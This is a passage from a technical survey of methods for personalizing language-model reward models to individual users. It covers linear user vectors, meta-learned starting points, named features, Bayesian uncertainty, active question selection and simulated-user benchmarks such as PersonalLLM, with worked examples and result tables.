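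Pairing each component with its negative brings the method close to logistic regression. Let g be the user's average score gap along component v. Since log(1 + exp(z)) − log(1 + exp(−z)) = z, the average loss of −v exceeds that of v by g. Only the difference between the weights on v and −v affects the combined head. This difference has the same sign as g, and is proportional to g when the gaps are small. The combined head then points along the user's average difference vector, restricted to the chosen components. One gradient step from zero on the logistic loss gives the same direction.

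In the two-feature example, after the user prefers B over A, the four heads (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) combine into (−0.23, 0.38), close to the penalised fit of (−0.24, 0.47). DRM's adaptation can therefore be read as a logistic regression that starts at zero and stops early. Luo and colleagues also rescale the features using the user's comparisons, so the details differ.

Their test of PCA heads against random heads used this method, treating each RPR attribute as a user and averaging over 20 draws of five comparisons. The table gives the percentage of comparisons ranked correctly for each attribute. "Random heads" means whichever of two kinds of random head did better overall on that model.

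| Attribute | 2B: single head | 2B: random heads | 2B: DRM | 8B: single head | 8B: random heads | 8B: DRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-friendliness | 50.6 | 71.3 | 78.9 | 68.5 | 73.0 | 81.2 |
| Narrative and storytelling | 66.2 | 78.2 | 87.1 | 82.5 | 89.2 | 94.6 |
| Linguistic creativity | 81.7 | 92.0 | 95.3 | 84.6 | 88.7 | 94.5 |
| Scientific rigour | 88.1 | 90.7 | 90.7 | 96.4 | 95.6 | 96.9 |
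| Humour and entertainment | 69.0 | 90.7 | 97.5 | 90.5 | 91.9 | 99.1 |
| Overall | 71.4 | 84.8 | 90.0 | 84.4 | 87.5 | 93.1 |

Random heads achieve about 70 per cent of DRM's overall gain on the 2B model and about a third on the 8B model. The derivation above suggests that they work because heads that happen to match the user's choices get more weight, which moves the mixture towards the user's average difference vector whichever directions it starts from. But their results are erratic, and the kind of random head that did better on the 2B model scored 82.3 per cent on the 8B model, below the single head.

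Luo and colleagues also trained a set of heads in HyRe's style. These reached 72.1 and 83.2 per cent, about the same as a single head, and the results were the same to three decimal places whichever five comparisons were drawn. Reweighting can't change anything if all the heads rank responses in nearly the same way, and Luo and colleagues conclude that the heads lacked diversity.

The gains were smaller on RewardBench, where the method had 15 comparisons per category. Accuracy rose from 73.3 to 81.4 per cent on the 2B model and from 87.1 to 88.5 per cent on the 8B model, though the 8B model's accuracy on safety and reasoning fell slightly. With only three comparisons, the results were unstable, and using fewer heads sometimes helped. The users simulated by RPR attributes are also unusually easy to learn, because every comparison applies one stated criterion, while a real person's five answers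 would reflect several preferences and some carelessness.

### Training the starting point

The population average is a natural starting point, but it need not be the one from which a few comparisons help most. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, train the starting point for that purpose. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), adapts an existing technique called model-agnostic meta-learning to user vectors. The reward is again a weighted sum of shared scores on frozen features, with K = 2. Each round of training has two stages:

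1. The program draws a small batch of users and splits each user's comparisons into a support set (10 per cent) and a query set (90 per cent). Starting from the common weights w₀, it takes one gradient step on the support set, which gives w_u = w₀ − α∇L_support(w₀).
2. It measures the loss of each w_u on that user's query set, and changes w₀ and the shared scoring functions to reduce this loss.

The second stage differentiates through the step in the first, so training favors starting weights that predict well after the step, even if they predict poorly before it. Training can also tune how much one step changes a user's rewards by adjusting the scale of the shared scores. With a plain gradient step, doubling the scores doubles the change in the weights and therefore quadruples the change in the rewards. A new user's weights take only one or a few steps from w₀, so they can't grow without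 limit, even if the answers are separable.

MRM also gives more influence to users whose query loss is still high. It multiplies each user's loss L by σ((L − τ)/0.5), where τ is the median loss in the batch. The factor is 0.73 for a user whose loss is 0.5 above the median and 0.27 for a user whose loss is 0.5 below it.

Cai and colleagues tested MRM on PRISM and on comparisons of Reddit summaries by 40 prolific raters. They trained on half the users and adapted to the other half, using up to 50 comparisons for each new Reddit rater, and repeated this for 20 random splits. The table shows percentage accuracy on the new users, and every row uses the same frozen features.

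| Method | PRISM | Reddit, 100 training comparisons per rater | Reddit, 150 training comparisons per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 59.5 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| One model for everyone | 64.2 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| LoRe | 63.1 | 68.6 | 68.8 |
| MRM | 64.9 | 69.0 | 69.5 |

MRM beats a single shared model by 0.7 to 1.3 points, while retraining a shared model on these datasets improves on the original by about 5 points. The paper's headline results, such as 65.2 per cent on PRISM, use features from a newer reward model, so they aren't comparable with the other rows.

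It isn't clear how much of the lead comes from adapting to individuals. When Cai and colleagues replaced the trained starting point, w₀, with weights fitted separately for each user, accuracy on PRISM fell from 64.9 to 63.1 per cent, level with LoRe. But in their three ablations they never scored new users with w₀ alone, which would isolate the effect of the personal step. That step looks very small as they describe it, because the first step of the Adam optimiser changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, which is 0.001 on PRISM. Such a change would alter few rankings unless the shared scores differ by hundreds. Accuracy was also only slightly lower with one shared score (K = 1) than with two, and a user's weight on a single score can't change any ranking without changing sign. Accuracy on new users did rise as they supplied more comparisons, however, which shouldn't happen if the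 step had no effect.

Cai and colleagues also report accuracy for the worst-served tenth of new PRISM users, which rose from 36.1 to 37.9 per cent with the trained starting point. Both figures are below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, partly because each person has few test comparisons. If the model's true accuracy were 65 per cent for everyone and each person had 15 test comparisons, the worst tenth would still average about 43 per cent by chance.

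### Using named features

*FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) keeps the logistic fit but replaces the learned directions with named features. It assumes that every user answers the same questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions, each with several possible responses. GPT-4o reads the whole questionnaire, but no user's answers, and proposes 20 features on which the responses differ, such as humour. For each feature, it also describes what scores of 1 and 5 mean.

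A small language model then scores every response on every feature. The method averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the most likely one. If the model puts most of its probability on 3 and 4, the result lies between them and keeps some of the model's uncertainty.

A user picks one response out of several, so the fit uses the extension of the Bradley-Terry model to more than two options:

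P(response r) = exp(w · φ(r)) / Σ_k exp(w · φ(r_k))

Here φ(r) is the list of 20 scores. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model. The log-likelihood is again concave in w, so fitting the 20 weights is a convex problem. The objective has no penalty, which is less risky here than with five comparisons. A choice among four responses implies three pairwise ones, so 50 answers give 150 comparisons.

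Thonet and colleagues built two datasets in which GPT-4o made the choices. In DnD, 10 fantasy characters choose among three actions in each situation. In ELIP, 8 users choose among four explanations, and their tastes combine expertise, length and tone. The fits used 64 answers per DnD character and 50 per ELIP user. The table gives the percentage of choices predicted correctly on unseen questions. Phi-4-Mini scored the features and was also the backbone of the separate reward models.

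| Method | DnD | ELIP |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3 | 25.0 |
| Separate reward model fine-tuned for each user | 63.9 | 72.0 |
| 20 weights on named features | 69.4 | 75.3 |

The fine-tuned models had largely memorised their training answers, predicting 96 per cent or more of them, while the 20 weights predicted 75 per cent on DnD and 81 per cent on ELIP. The advantage of named features shrank to 1.3 points on DnD and 0.1 on ELIP when Llama-3.2-3B replaced Phi-4-Mini, so the method depends on how well the small model scores the features. On ELIP, accuracy held up with as few as 16 answers.

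Fitting all eight ELIP users took about 7 seconds on a CPU, while the fine-tuned models took 50 minutes on a high-end GPU. However, scoring new responses takes more computation, because each response needs 20 passes through the small language model, one per feature, whereas a final-layer method needs one pass through its backbone.

Named features remove the ambiguity of learned coordinates, because a change of basis can't alter what the weight on humour means. Users could inspect their weights and switch off a feature they object to, as Thonet and colleagues suggest. But the weights can still be hard to interpret. If the humorous replies in the questionnaire are also the informal ones, we can't tell from a user's choices which of the two features should get the weight.

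A fixed list of features also can't represent a preference that nobody thought to include. The two datasets hardly test this limitation, because GPT-4o wrote the responses, proposed the features and made the choices.

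## Measuring uncertainty and choosing which comparisons to ask for

Even after ten answers, some of the weights in a fitted vector may be little more than guesses, and the vector alone doesn't show which ones, so a system can't use it to choose the next comparison. In the running example, the user chose the warm response B over the detailed response A. The penalised fit, (−0.24, 0.47), gives that choice a probability of 0.76, and (0.5, 0.9) gives it 0.79, so the choice hardly distinguishes the two vectors. A system that stores only the first vector can't work out which comparison would settle whether the user likes detail.

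### A distribution over user vectors

The remedy is to keep a probability for every possible user vector. Bayes' rule gives this posterior distribution. With a_i as the K score gaps of the i-th comparison, chosen response minus rejected one,

p(w | answers) ∝ p(w) × σ(w · a₁) × σ(w · a₂) × … × σ(w · a_n)

The prior, p(w), describes which vectors are plausible before the user has answered anything. If the prior is normal with mean zero and variance 1/λ in every direction, the posterior peaks at ŵ, the logistic fit with penalty strength λ.

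The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature there. The curvature is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the penalised loss:

H = λI + Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) a_i a_iᵀ

Here p_i is the fitted probability of the user's i-th choice, and the covariance matrix of the normal distribution is H⁻¹. Each comparison adds information only along its own direction a_i, and it adds the most when p_i is near one half.

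After the user chooses B over A, a = (−1, 2) and p = 0.76, so p(1 − p) = 0.18. The squared length of a is 5, so with λ = 1 the curvature along (−1, 2) rises from 1 to 1 + 0.18 × 5 = 1.90, and the variance falls from 1 to about 0.53. The variance along the perpendicular direction, (2, 1), is still 1. The next pair should therefore differ along (2, 1), with one reply higher in both detail and warmth, such as a reply with detail 3 and warmth 2 against one with detail 1 and warmth 1.

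The approximate variance is slightly too small here, since the exact posterior variance along (−1, 2) is 0.60. A small variance doesn't mean that the user has answered consistently. If the user sees A and B again and picks B again, the approximate variance falls to 0.42. If the user switches to A, it falls further, to 0.29, because contradictory answers are good evidence that the user is nearly indifferent between the two.

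### Sampling vectors instead

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws vectors from the posterior without assuming that it is normal. The Metropolis algorithm starts from any vector and proposes a small random change. If the new vector has a higher posterior density, the algorithm moves to it. If not, the algorithm moves with a probability equal to the new density divided by the old one, and otherwise stays where it is. Over many steps, the vectors it records follow the posterior distribution.

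Robotics researchers used this approach for linear rewards before anyone applied it to chatbots. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, showed people pairs of trajectories in a driving simulator and inferred their weights on features such as keeping speed and avoiding collisions. They used an adaptive version of the algorithm, which adjusts its steps to the vectors it has already found. Their prior was uniform over a limited range of weights. Without that limit, it would give no valid distribution when the answers are separable.

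The closest precedent for sampling a reward model's head is *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020). Its method, Bayesian REX, freezes all but the last layer of a reward network and samples that layer's weights with MCMC. Each demonstration passes through the network once, and every later step reuses the stored features. With K = 8 weights and ten answers, a step then takes about 80 multiplications, so even the 100,000 steps used in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) would take little compute.

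Averaging over sampled vectors gives better predictions than using the single best vector. If the user sees A and B again, the best vector gives B a probability of 0.76, but the average over the posterior is 0.72. The samples also show how badly a response might suit the user, so a cautious system can avoid one that scores well on average but poorly according to a tenth of the plausible vectors.

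Samples are less useful for finding the response with the highest expected reward, because the reward is linear in w and so its average over all samples equals the reward under the average vector. The 2019 paper compared optimising this mean reward with optimising the most probable reward on five video games, using 12 ranked demonstrations for each game. Both methods beat the best demonstration on four of the five games, but each failed on a different game.

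### Using the samples to choose a question

Robotics researchers mainly used the samples to choose the next question. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), a software library for this purpose, collects five selection rules. All five look only one question ahead, because finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable.

Volume removal, an early rule, looks for pairs on which both answers are equally likely given the current samples. Two identical responses meet that standard perfectly and teach nothing. Mutual information avoids this failure. If p_s = σ(w_s · a) is the probability of a choice under sample w_s, and h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome in bits, the expected information from a question is

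h(average of p_s) − average of h(p_s)

The formula favours questions that the system can't predict but that each plausible user could answer confidently. For identical responses, both terms are 1 bit, so the difference is zero. In the example, the pair with gap (2, 1) scores 0.37 bits, and showing A and B again scores 0.23 bits.

*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) tested the two rules on people, giving each participant 15 questions chosen by each rule. Participants found the mutual-information questions easier, and in two simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour learned from those questions. A follow-up, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), adds a condition for when to stop asking.

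Two other rules use the samples more directly. Katz and colleagues choose two sampled vectors that are both probable but far apart, and show the user the best trajectory under each. They did this because choosing questions by mutual information had produced odd ones, such as whether a car should crash repeatedly or leave the road and drive backwards. Thompson sampling, in its usual form, also shows the best option under a randomly drawn vector, which keeps the options reasonable while the system is still learning.

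Bıyık and colleagues note in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) that these methods take time because each answer requires a new round of sampling and a new search for the best question. Choosing several questions at once reduces the waiting, but the top-scoring questions tend to be nearly identical, so the paper includes methods that force a batch to be diverse.

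### PReF's rule

PReF, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, avoids sampling by working with a confidence set, a region that contains the user's true vector with high probability. After each answer, it refits the user vector by penalised logistic regression and then chooses the next pair as follows:

1. It defines the set of vectors w whose distance from the fit ŵ, √((w − ŵ)ᵀ H(w) (w − ŵ)), is at most γ. Here H(w) is the Hessian above, computed with the probabilities that w itself predicts. A theorem about logistic regression guarantees that, with probability 1 − δ, the true vector is in this set after every answer. The radius γ grows in proportion to K log(t/δ), where t is the number of answers.
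2. Because H(w) changes from one vector to the next, the set has an awkward shape and is hard to search. PReF replaces H(w) with H(ŵ), which turns the set into an ellipsoid, and enlarges the radius to a value ζ so that the guarantee still holds.
3. It scores a candidate pair by the largest error that its predicted score gap could contain. For an ellipsoid, this has a simple formula, ζ √(aᵀ H⁻¹ a).
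4. The best direction of a given length is the eigenvector ν of H⁻¹ with the largest eigenvalue, which is the direction that the user's answers have tested least. PReF tries to generate one response with scores ν/2 and another with scores −ν/2, so that their gap is ν.

Apart from ζ, the score is the standard deviation of the score gap under the Laplace approximation. It is 2.24 for the pair with gap (2, 1) and 1.62 for repeating the comparison of A and B, so PReF also picks the pair that tests detail and warmth together.

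The enlarged radius ζ contains a factor of e^K, which is about 400 for K = 6 and 3,000 for K = 8. Shenfeld and colleagues reply that this factor doesn't affect their choice of questions and that the method works well in practice, which they take as a sign that a tighter bound exists. They are right about the choice of questions, because ζ is the same for every candidate pair. But a bound this loose can't show how accurately the system has estimated a user's weights or when it can stop asking questions. Their proof also gives a weaker bound than the one they state. The proof multiplies the radius by an exponential of γ, and γ grows with log(t/δ), so for a fixed penalty the radius grows as a power of the number of answers, not logarithmically.

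The score also ignores how predictable the answer is. Suppose the prior is centred on the population average, (1, 0.3), instead of zero. The average user would choose the reply with more detail and more warmth 91 per cent of the time. The expected information from that question drops to 0.28 bits, barely above the 0.24 bits from showing A and B again, while PReF's score for the question stays at 2.24. A language model also may not be able to write two sensible replies whose scores match ν/2 and −ν/2.

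### How many answers PReF needs

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on new simulated users in the Attributes and PRISM data, with GPT-4o supplying the choices. They scored the fitted rewards by AUC-ROC, which measures how well the rewards separate pairs in which the user prefers the first response from pairs in which the user prefers the second. Guessing scores 50 per cent. With fewer than ten answers from a user, PReF scored 10 to 15 per cent higher than a single reward model for everyone, and it needed only five answers to overtake that model. A separate model for each user did poorly and needed more than 500 comparisons to reach its full performance.

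With simulated users, 15 answers about pairs chosen by the rule gave the same performance as more than 40 answers about randomly chosen pairs. The study with human raters also used the rule to choose the 15 comparisons for fitting, but it had no group with randomly chosen pairs, so it doesn't show whether the rule saves questions with real people.

On Attributes, Shenfeld and colleagues also compared PReF with VPL, which uses an encoder network to infer a code for the user, and PAL, which scores responses by their distance from an ideal point. The results are labeled AUC-ROC in the text but win rates in the caption, and their margins of error are about two points.

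| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77 | 83 | 85 |
| VPL | 78 | 80 | 80 |
| PAL | 56 | 59 | 61 |

PReF has no advantage over VPL at five answers. It pulls ahead later because its fit keeps improving, while VPL's encoder gains nothing from answers 11 to 20. On PRISM, Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with the instructions participants had written for their ideal chatbot. According to the simulated judge, responses generated from these instructions beat unpersonalized ones 61.9 per cent of the time, while PReF's responses did so 76.7 per cent of the time with five answers and 80.2 per cent with ten.

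### Questions that serve the user as well

PReF chooses questions to learn the whole vector, but finding a good answer to one prompt doesn't require that. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) introduces UserAlign, which generates a pool of 20 to 40 responses and looks for the user's favourite. It asks the user to compare the best response under the current fit with the one that could score furthest above it under any vector in the confidence set. It stops when no response could score higher than the current best by more than a chosen margin ε.

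With a confidence set of the usual kind, UserAlign is guaranteed to return a response within ε of the best with high probability. However, such a set is too large to be useful after a few answers. It contains every vector up to length S whose loss exceeds the best fit's by at most

10K log(St/4K + e) + 2(e − 2 + S) log(1/δ)

For K = 2, S = 3, δ = 0.05 and ten answers, this allowance is about 60. If difference vectors have length at most one, as the theory assumes, no permitted vector can have a loss above 31 on those answers. The set therefore still contains every permitted vector, even in two dimensions.

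UserAlign avoids this by treating every answer as error-free. An answer of "B over A" then eliminates every vector that scores A higher, which is half of the plane. The set shrinks much faster, but the guarantee no longer applies. A user whose true vector is (0.5, 0.9) picks A 21 per cent of the time, and that answer would permanently eliminate the true vector.

In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) study a setting where a student sees two answers to each of 24 questions, written in two of six teaching styles, and picks one. The system's regret is the total amount by which both displayed answers fall short of the student's favourite style, so an unappealing answer adds to regret even if it is informative. Their method, CODuel, starts with no data and learns its prior from earlier students' sessions. The prior is a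 mixture of several distributions, so it can represent a population that divides into types, for which the average user is a poor starting point.

On students and topics not used in development, CODuel reduced avoidable regret by 44 to 48 per cent compared with showing random pairs. This is a little over half the reduction that the best fixed vector for each student, chosen in hindsight, would have achieved. A language model simulated all the students. Its choices matched those of two of the researchers on 73 and 74 per cent of comparisons, and they agreed with each other on 70 per cent.

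### Inferring the distribution with a network

Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), the method in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, infers a distribution for each user with a network instead of computing a posterior. An encoder turns each of the user's comparisons into a normal distribution with mean μ_i and variance σ_i² in a shared space. VRF multiplies these together, which gives

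μ_u = Σ μ_i/σ_i² ÷ Σ 1/σ_i², and σ_u² = 1 ÷ Σ 1/σ_i²

Comparisons with a small variance therefore count for more. Each of the K shared reward functions has a normal distribution in the same space as the user's. VRF measures the squared distance between the user's distribution and each function's distribution, counting differences in both mean and spread. It then converts these distances into simplex weights that give closer functions more weight.

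The method is meant to be less certain about users who have varied tastes or have given few comparisons. But the formula for σ_u doesn't depend on whether the μ_i agree. Two comparisons with variances of 1 give a σ_u² of ½ whether their means are identical or are 1 and −1. Any extra uncertainty about a user with varied tastes has to come from the encoder, which sees one comparison at a time.

VRF also replaces the usual reward gap in the Bradley-Terry probability with

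m / √(1 + πs²/8)

where m is the average of the K score gaps under the user's weights and s² is their variance under the same weights. If two reward functions with equal weights give gaps of 3 and −1, then m = 1 and s² = 4, and the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.65. This variance measures how much the reward functions disagree about a pair, not how little the system knows about the user. A user known with certainty to be an equal blend of the two gets the same reduction. Since dividing by a positive number never changes the sign of m, the correction can't change a ranking directly. It affects accuracy only through training.

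The experiments fine-tuned a reward model with 0.6 billion parameters. The table gives percentage accuracy on new users, averaged over five runs. PersonalLLM uses other reward models to simulate users, and the version used here has the most diverse preferences. Reddit and PRISM contain real people's choices.

| Method | PersonalLLM | Reddit summaries, 150 comparisons per training user | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
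| One model for everyone | 90.5 | 60.4 | 60.2 |
| PAL | 89.3 | 60.6 | 60.8 |
| LoRe | 88.6 | 61.0 | 59.7 |
| VRF | 95.1 | 62.4 | 61.6 |

On real people, VRF beat the best alternative by 1.4 points on Reddit and 0.8 on PRISM, and results varied by 0.5 to 1.1 points between runs. Its probabilities were much better calibrated than the common model's on PRISM, where their average distance from the observed frequencies was 2.7 percentage points, down from 8.4. On Reddit with 150 comparisons, that distance was slightly larger than the common model's, at 12.2 points, up from 11.6. Because the baseline is the common model, these calibration results don't separate the benefit of modelling uncertainty from that of personalization. Replacing the corrected loss with the ordinary one cut accuracy on new PRISM users to 58.1 per cent, below the common model, which suggests that VRF's parts were tuned to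 work together.

VRF's practical advantage is speed. Once the backbone has processed the comparisons, VRF computes a new user's weights in 0.6 milliseconds, while methods that fit the weights by gradient descent take 83 to 114 milliseconds.

### When diversity among users might replace deliberate questions

A system could learn from the responses it would have shown anyway, without asking special questions. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, argues that this works if users are diverse enough. After every choice, the learner refits the shared scores and all the user vectors, then samples responses with probabilities that favour high predicted rewards. Its regret in each round is the reward the user would lose by receiving the model's top-ranked response.

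The condition concerns mistakes in the shared scores. For a wrong model, let g(x,y) be the error in the K scores of response y, measured relative to the average response to the prompt. User u's reward is then off by w_u · g. Averaged over users, the squared error is

gᵀ G g, where G = average of w_u w_uᵀ

Kang's condition concerns wrong models whose user vectors are almost exactly right but which still recommend worse responses, by at least some fixed average amount. It requires the average of gᵀ G g over prompts and responses to stay above some positive number for all of these models, however close their user vectors are to the truth. The effect of a harmful error on users' choices therefore cannot shrink to zero. A simpler requirement, that the users' vectors span all K dimensions, guarantees this. For example, the vectors (1, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.9) span two dimensions, but if every user's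 vector is a multiple of (1, 0.3), the vectors span only one.

Kang proves that when the condition holds, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. Otherwise, the regret of any learner in a broad class grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds.

The theorems also assume that the set of possible models is closed and bounded, with scores that vary continuously, and that each user's best response to a prompt beats every other by a fixed margin. Under these assumptions, the condition appears never to fail. If it failed, there would be a sequence of harmful models whose user vectors approach the true ones while gᵀ G g approaches zero. In the limit, such a model gives every user the correct reward for every response, so it recommends the correct responses. Because of the margin, models close enough to that limit recommend the same responses, so they can't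 be harmful. Kang's result for learning from a fixed dataset is consistent with this, since it has the same two assumptions and doesn't require diversity.

In the example, if everyone's vector is a multiple of (1, 0.3), an error along (0.3, −1) changes nobody's reward, so it can't lead to a bad recommendation for any of them. The error would matter for a new user with the vector (0.5, 0.9), but the theorem covers a fixed set of users who keep returning. Diversity among earlier users helps mainly by preparing V for new users, as in the guarantee of Park and colleagues.

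The learner still explores, because its random sampling gives every response some chance of appearing. Its regret doesn't count the responses actually shown, whereas Puech and colleagues count both of them. In Kang's simulation, each comparison included one response drawn uniformly at random. With ten users and K = 10, regret levelled off within 200,000 rounds, or about 20,000 comparisons per user. All the online runs used a single, highly diverse population, so they can't show what happens when diversity is low.

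## Drawing simulated users at random

When a fitted vector ranks 65 per cent of a real person's comparisons correctly, the researcher can't tell why it gets the rest wrong. The person may have answered carelessly, the features may miss something the person cares about, or the fit may have found the wrong vector. With simulated users, the researcher picks the true vector and can check the fit against it.

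Simulated users are also easier to obtain than real ones. In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) call human feedback the gold standard but point out that developers can't go back to a large, representative group of people every time they change a method. Methods that learn from earlier users also need thousands of them.

The recipe has four steps:

1. Draw a user vector w from a chosen distribution.
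2. Score a set of responses with the reward that w defines.
3. Turn the scores into comparisons, with or without noise.
4. Split the data, so that some users train the shared directions, others play the part of new users, and the test uses fresh prompts.

If the draw gives the head (0.5, 0.9) from the running example, a simulated user without noise always picks response B over response A, while one that follows the Bradley-Terry model picks B 79 per cent of the time.

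Leaving out the noise makes failures easier to diagnose, because the true reward then ranks every comparison correctly and any errors come from the method or its features. But noise-free answers don't reveal a vector's length. Users with the vectors (0.5, 0.9) and (1, 1.8) make identical choices without noise, but with noise the second user picks B 93 per cent of the time, more often than the first. Noise-free answers therefore can't test whether a method's predicted probabilities are right. They also make accuracy look high compared with results on real people, who sometimes contradict themselves.

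### Mixtures of ten reward models

PersonalLLM contains 10,402 prompts, each with eight responses from strong 2024 language models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Ten existing reward models score every response, and a simulated user's reward is a weighted sum of the ten scores. Zollo and colleagues expected the reward models' scores to agree on good versus bad responses but to differ over eight good ones.

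Each simulated user's weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces non-negative numbers that sum to one. To sample from it, a program can draw ten independent gamma-distributed numbers with shape α and divide each by their total. A small α puts nearly all of a user's weight on one reward model, and a large α makes the weights nearly equal.

The sum of a user's squared weights measures this concentration. It is 1 if one model has all the weight and 0.1 if all ten have the same weight. For a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α for each of ten components, the expected square of one weight is α(α+1) / (10α(10α+1)), so the expected sum is

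(α + 1) / (10α + 1)

The reciprocal gives a rough count of the models that matter to a typical user. The formula is right only if α applies to each component, and Zollo and colleagues describe it as one concentration parameter shared by all the components. If α were instead the total across components, each user's weight would be concentrated on even fewer models.

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on users drawn with three values of α. Each of 1,000 training users supplied 45 comparisons, and each of 1,000 new users supplied nine. The accuracies below are percentages, measured over both groups on 1,000 test prompts.

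| α | Their label | Expected sum of squares | Models that matter | One pooled head | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Very diverse | 0.99 | 1.0 | 86.4 | 86.5 | 85.7 | 93.8 |
| 0.01 | Moderately diverse | 0.92 | 1.1 | 87.5 | 89.0 | 86.6 | 94.1 |
| 0.1 | Near uniform | 0.55 | 1.8 | 93.2 | 92.4 | 91.7 | 96.0 |

The labels are misleading, because even "near uniform" users rely on the equivalent of about two of the ten models, and about 77 per cent of them give one model more than half of their weight. Even with α = 1, which makes every point of the simplex equally likely, a typical user would rely on the equivalent of only 5.5 models.

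At α = 0.001, about 96 per cent of users give a single model more than 99 per cent of their weight. The "very diverse" population therefore consists almost entirely of ten types, and a typical new user has about a hundred near-copies among the training users. LoRe's 93.3 per cent accuracy on new users in this setting mostly shows that nine comparisons are enough to tell which of ten known types a user is. It is weak evidence that LoRe works for users with new combinations of tastes.

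Zollo and colleagues had already found that users cluster very tightly around the ten models at α = 0.01, and ran their own experiments at α = 0.05. A later paper on fairness in personalized reward models, *PAFO* (2026), still uses a very small value, drawing 100 users with α = 0.001 to strengthen their biases.

### Why these users suit LoRe

LoRe assumes that each user is a non-negative mixture of K shared scores, and every PersonalLLM user is a non-negative mixture of ten reward models' scores. If heads on the frozen features could reproduce the ten reward models, LoRe with K = 10 could represent all the users exactly. No user gives a reward model negative weight, so the simplex constraint doesn't limit LoRe here. Small values of α also help because they put users near the corners of the simplex, and LoRe's columns are easiest to determine when some users are at the corners.

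The training users supplied 45,000 comparisons, about 18 times as many as in LoRe's PRISM experiment. Each comparison pairs a user's favourite of the eight responses with their least favourite, which leaves out pairs the user likes almost equally. That probably explains how one pooled head can rank 86 per cent of comparisons correctly in a population with ten distinct types.

But matching the assumption doesn't guarantee success. PAL also uses simplex weights, and it did slightly worse than the pooled head in all three settings. In the VRF experiments, LoRe did worse than the common model on PersonalLLM's most diverse users.

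### How closely the mixtures resemble people

Zollo and colleagues compared their simulated users with 500 written personas. They put each persona's description into the prompt of one of the ten reward models and used it to score the responses. A majority of the simulated users preferred the same response on only about half of the prompts, compared with close to 90 per cent for the personas. This is good evidence that the simulated users disagree with one another more than personas scored this way. The same personas might have disagreed more if a chat model had played them, since developers don't train reward models to play roles.

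They also had the simulated users answer survey questions from OpinionQA, a dataset that records how Americans answered the same questions. A score of 1 means the simulated population's answers have the same distribution as the public's. The simulated users scored 0.839 against the US population as a whole. For 59 of 60 demographic groups, they scored higher than the language models in the original study, mostly by 0.01 to 0.02.

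This test compares whole populations, so it can't show that any one simulated user has a combination of tastes that a real person might have. Zollo and colleagues don't claim that it does. They present PersonalLLM as a demanding testbed for methods and list the realism of its users among its limitations.

### Normal and uniform draws

Weights drawn from a normal distribution can be negative, so simulated users can dislike a feature. The mean and standard deviation of the distribution control how much users disagree with each other. Suppose the weights on detail and warmth are independent, with means 1 and 0.3 and the same standard deviation s, and the average user scores A 0.4 higher than B. With s = 0.1, 96 per cent of users prefer A. With s = 0.5, 64 per cent do, and with s = 2 the population is split almost evenly.

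Centring the distribution of user weights on zero makes any personalized method look good. Each user is then as likely to be drawn as one with the opposite preferences, so a single head trained on everyone's data can do no better than guessing on new prompts, and beating it is little evidence that a method works well. To simulate a realistic population, a researcher can choose the centre and spread so that simulated users disagree about as often as real annotators do.

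A normal draw also favours some methods, much as the Dirichlet draw favours LoRe. For example, penalised logistic regression has the right prior for normally drawn users if the penalty's strength and centre match the draw.

The result also depends on the columns of V. Standard normal weights on the columns (1, 0) and (0, 1) make users' tastes for detail and warmth independent and equally variable. The columns (1, 0) and (1, 1) can produce the same heads, but drawing their weights from the same distribution makes the taste for detail twice as variable as the taste for warmth, measured by variance, and gives the two tastes a correlation of 0.71.

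Drawing each weight uniformly between −1 and 1 favours users who care about everything. The permitted vectors fill a cube, which extends √K times further towards a corner than along an axis. With K = 10 weights, a direction towards a corner is 100,000 times as likely as a direction along an axis, so users who care about only one or two things almost never appear. Drawing each weight from a normal distribution centred on zero and scaling the vector to length one makes all directions equally likely, but it also produces few such users.

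### RBD's signed personas

Eldagla and colleagues wanted users who care strongly about a few things and are indifferent to the rest. For the simulated population used to test RBD, they gave each of 60 users positive weights on a few of ten concepts, negative weights on a few others and zero on the remainder. The concepts are directions in feature space, and a response's score on a concept is its projection onto that direction, divided by the standard deviation across all responses. User u's true head is therefore

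v_u = (ω₁/s₁) c₁ + (ω₂/s₂) c₂ + … + (ω₁₀/s₁₀) c₁₀

where ω_j is the user's weight on concept j, c_j is the concept's direction and s_j is the standard deviation.

Two randomly drawn users can be so similar that no method could tell them apart. Eldagla and colleagues therefore rejected any candidate whose true head was too similar to an existing user's. They compared heads v_u rather than weights ω because the concepts' standard deviations differ by a factor of up to five. For example, suppose two perpendicular concepts have standard deviations 1 and 0.2, and two users have weights (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The weights have a cosine similarity of 0, but dividing them by the standard deviations gives heads (1, 5) and (−1, 5), which have a similarity of 0.92. When the researchers ran the check on unscaled directions, it accepted pairs of users whose heads had a similarity of about 0.95.

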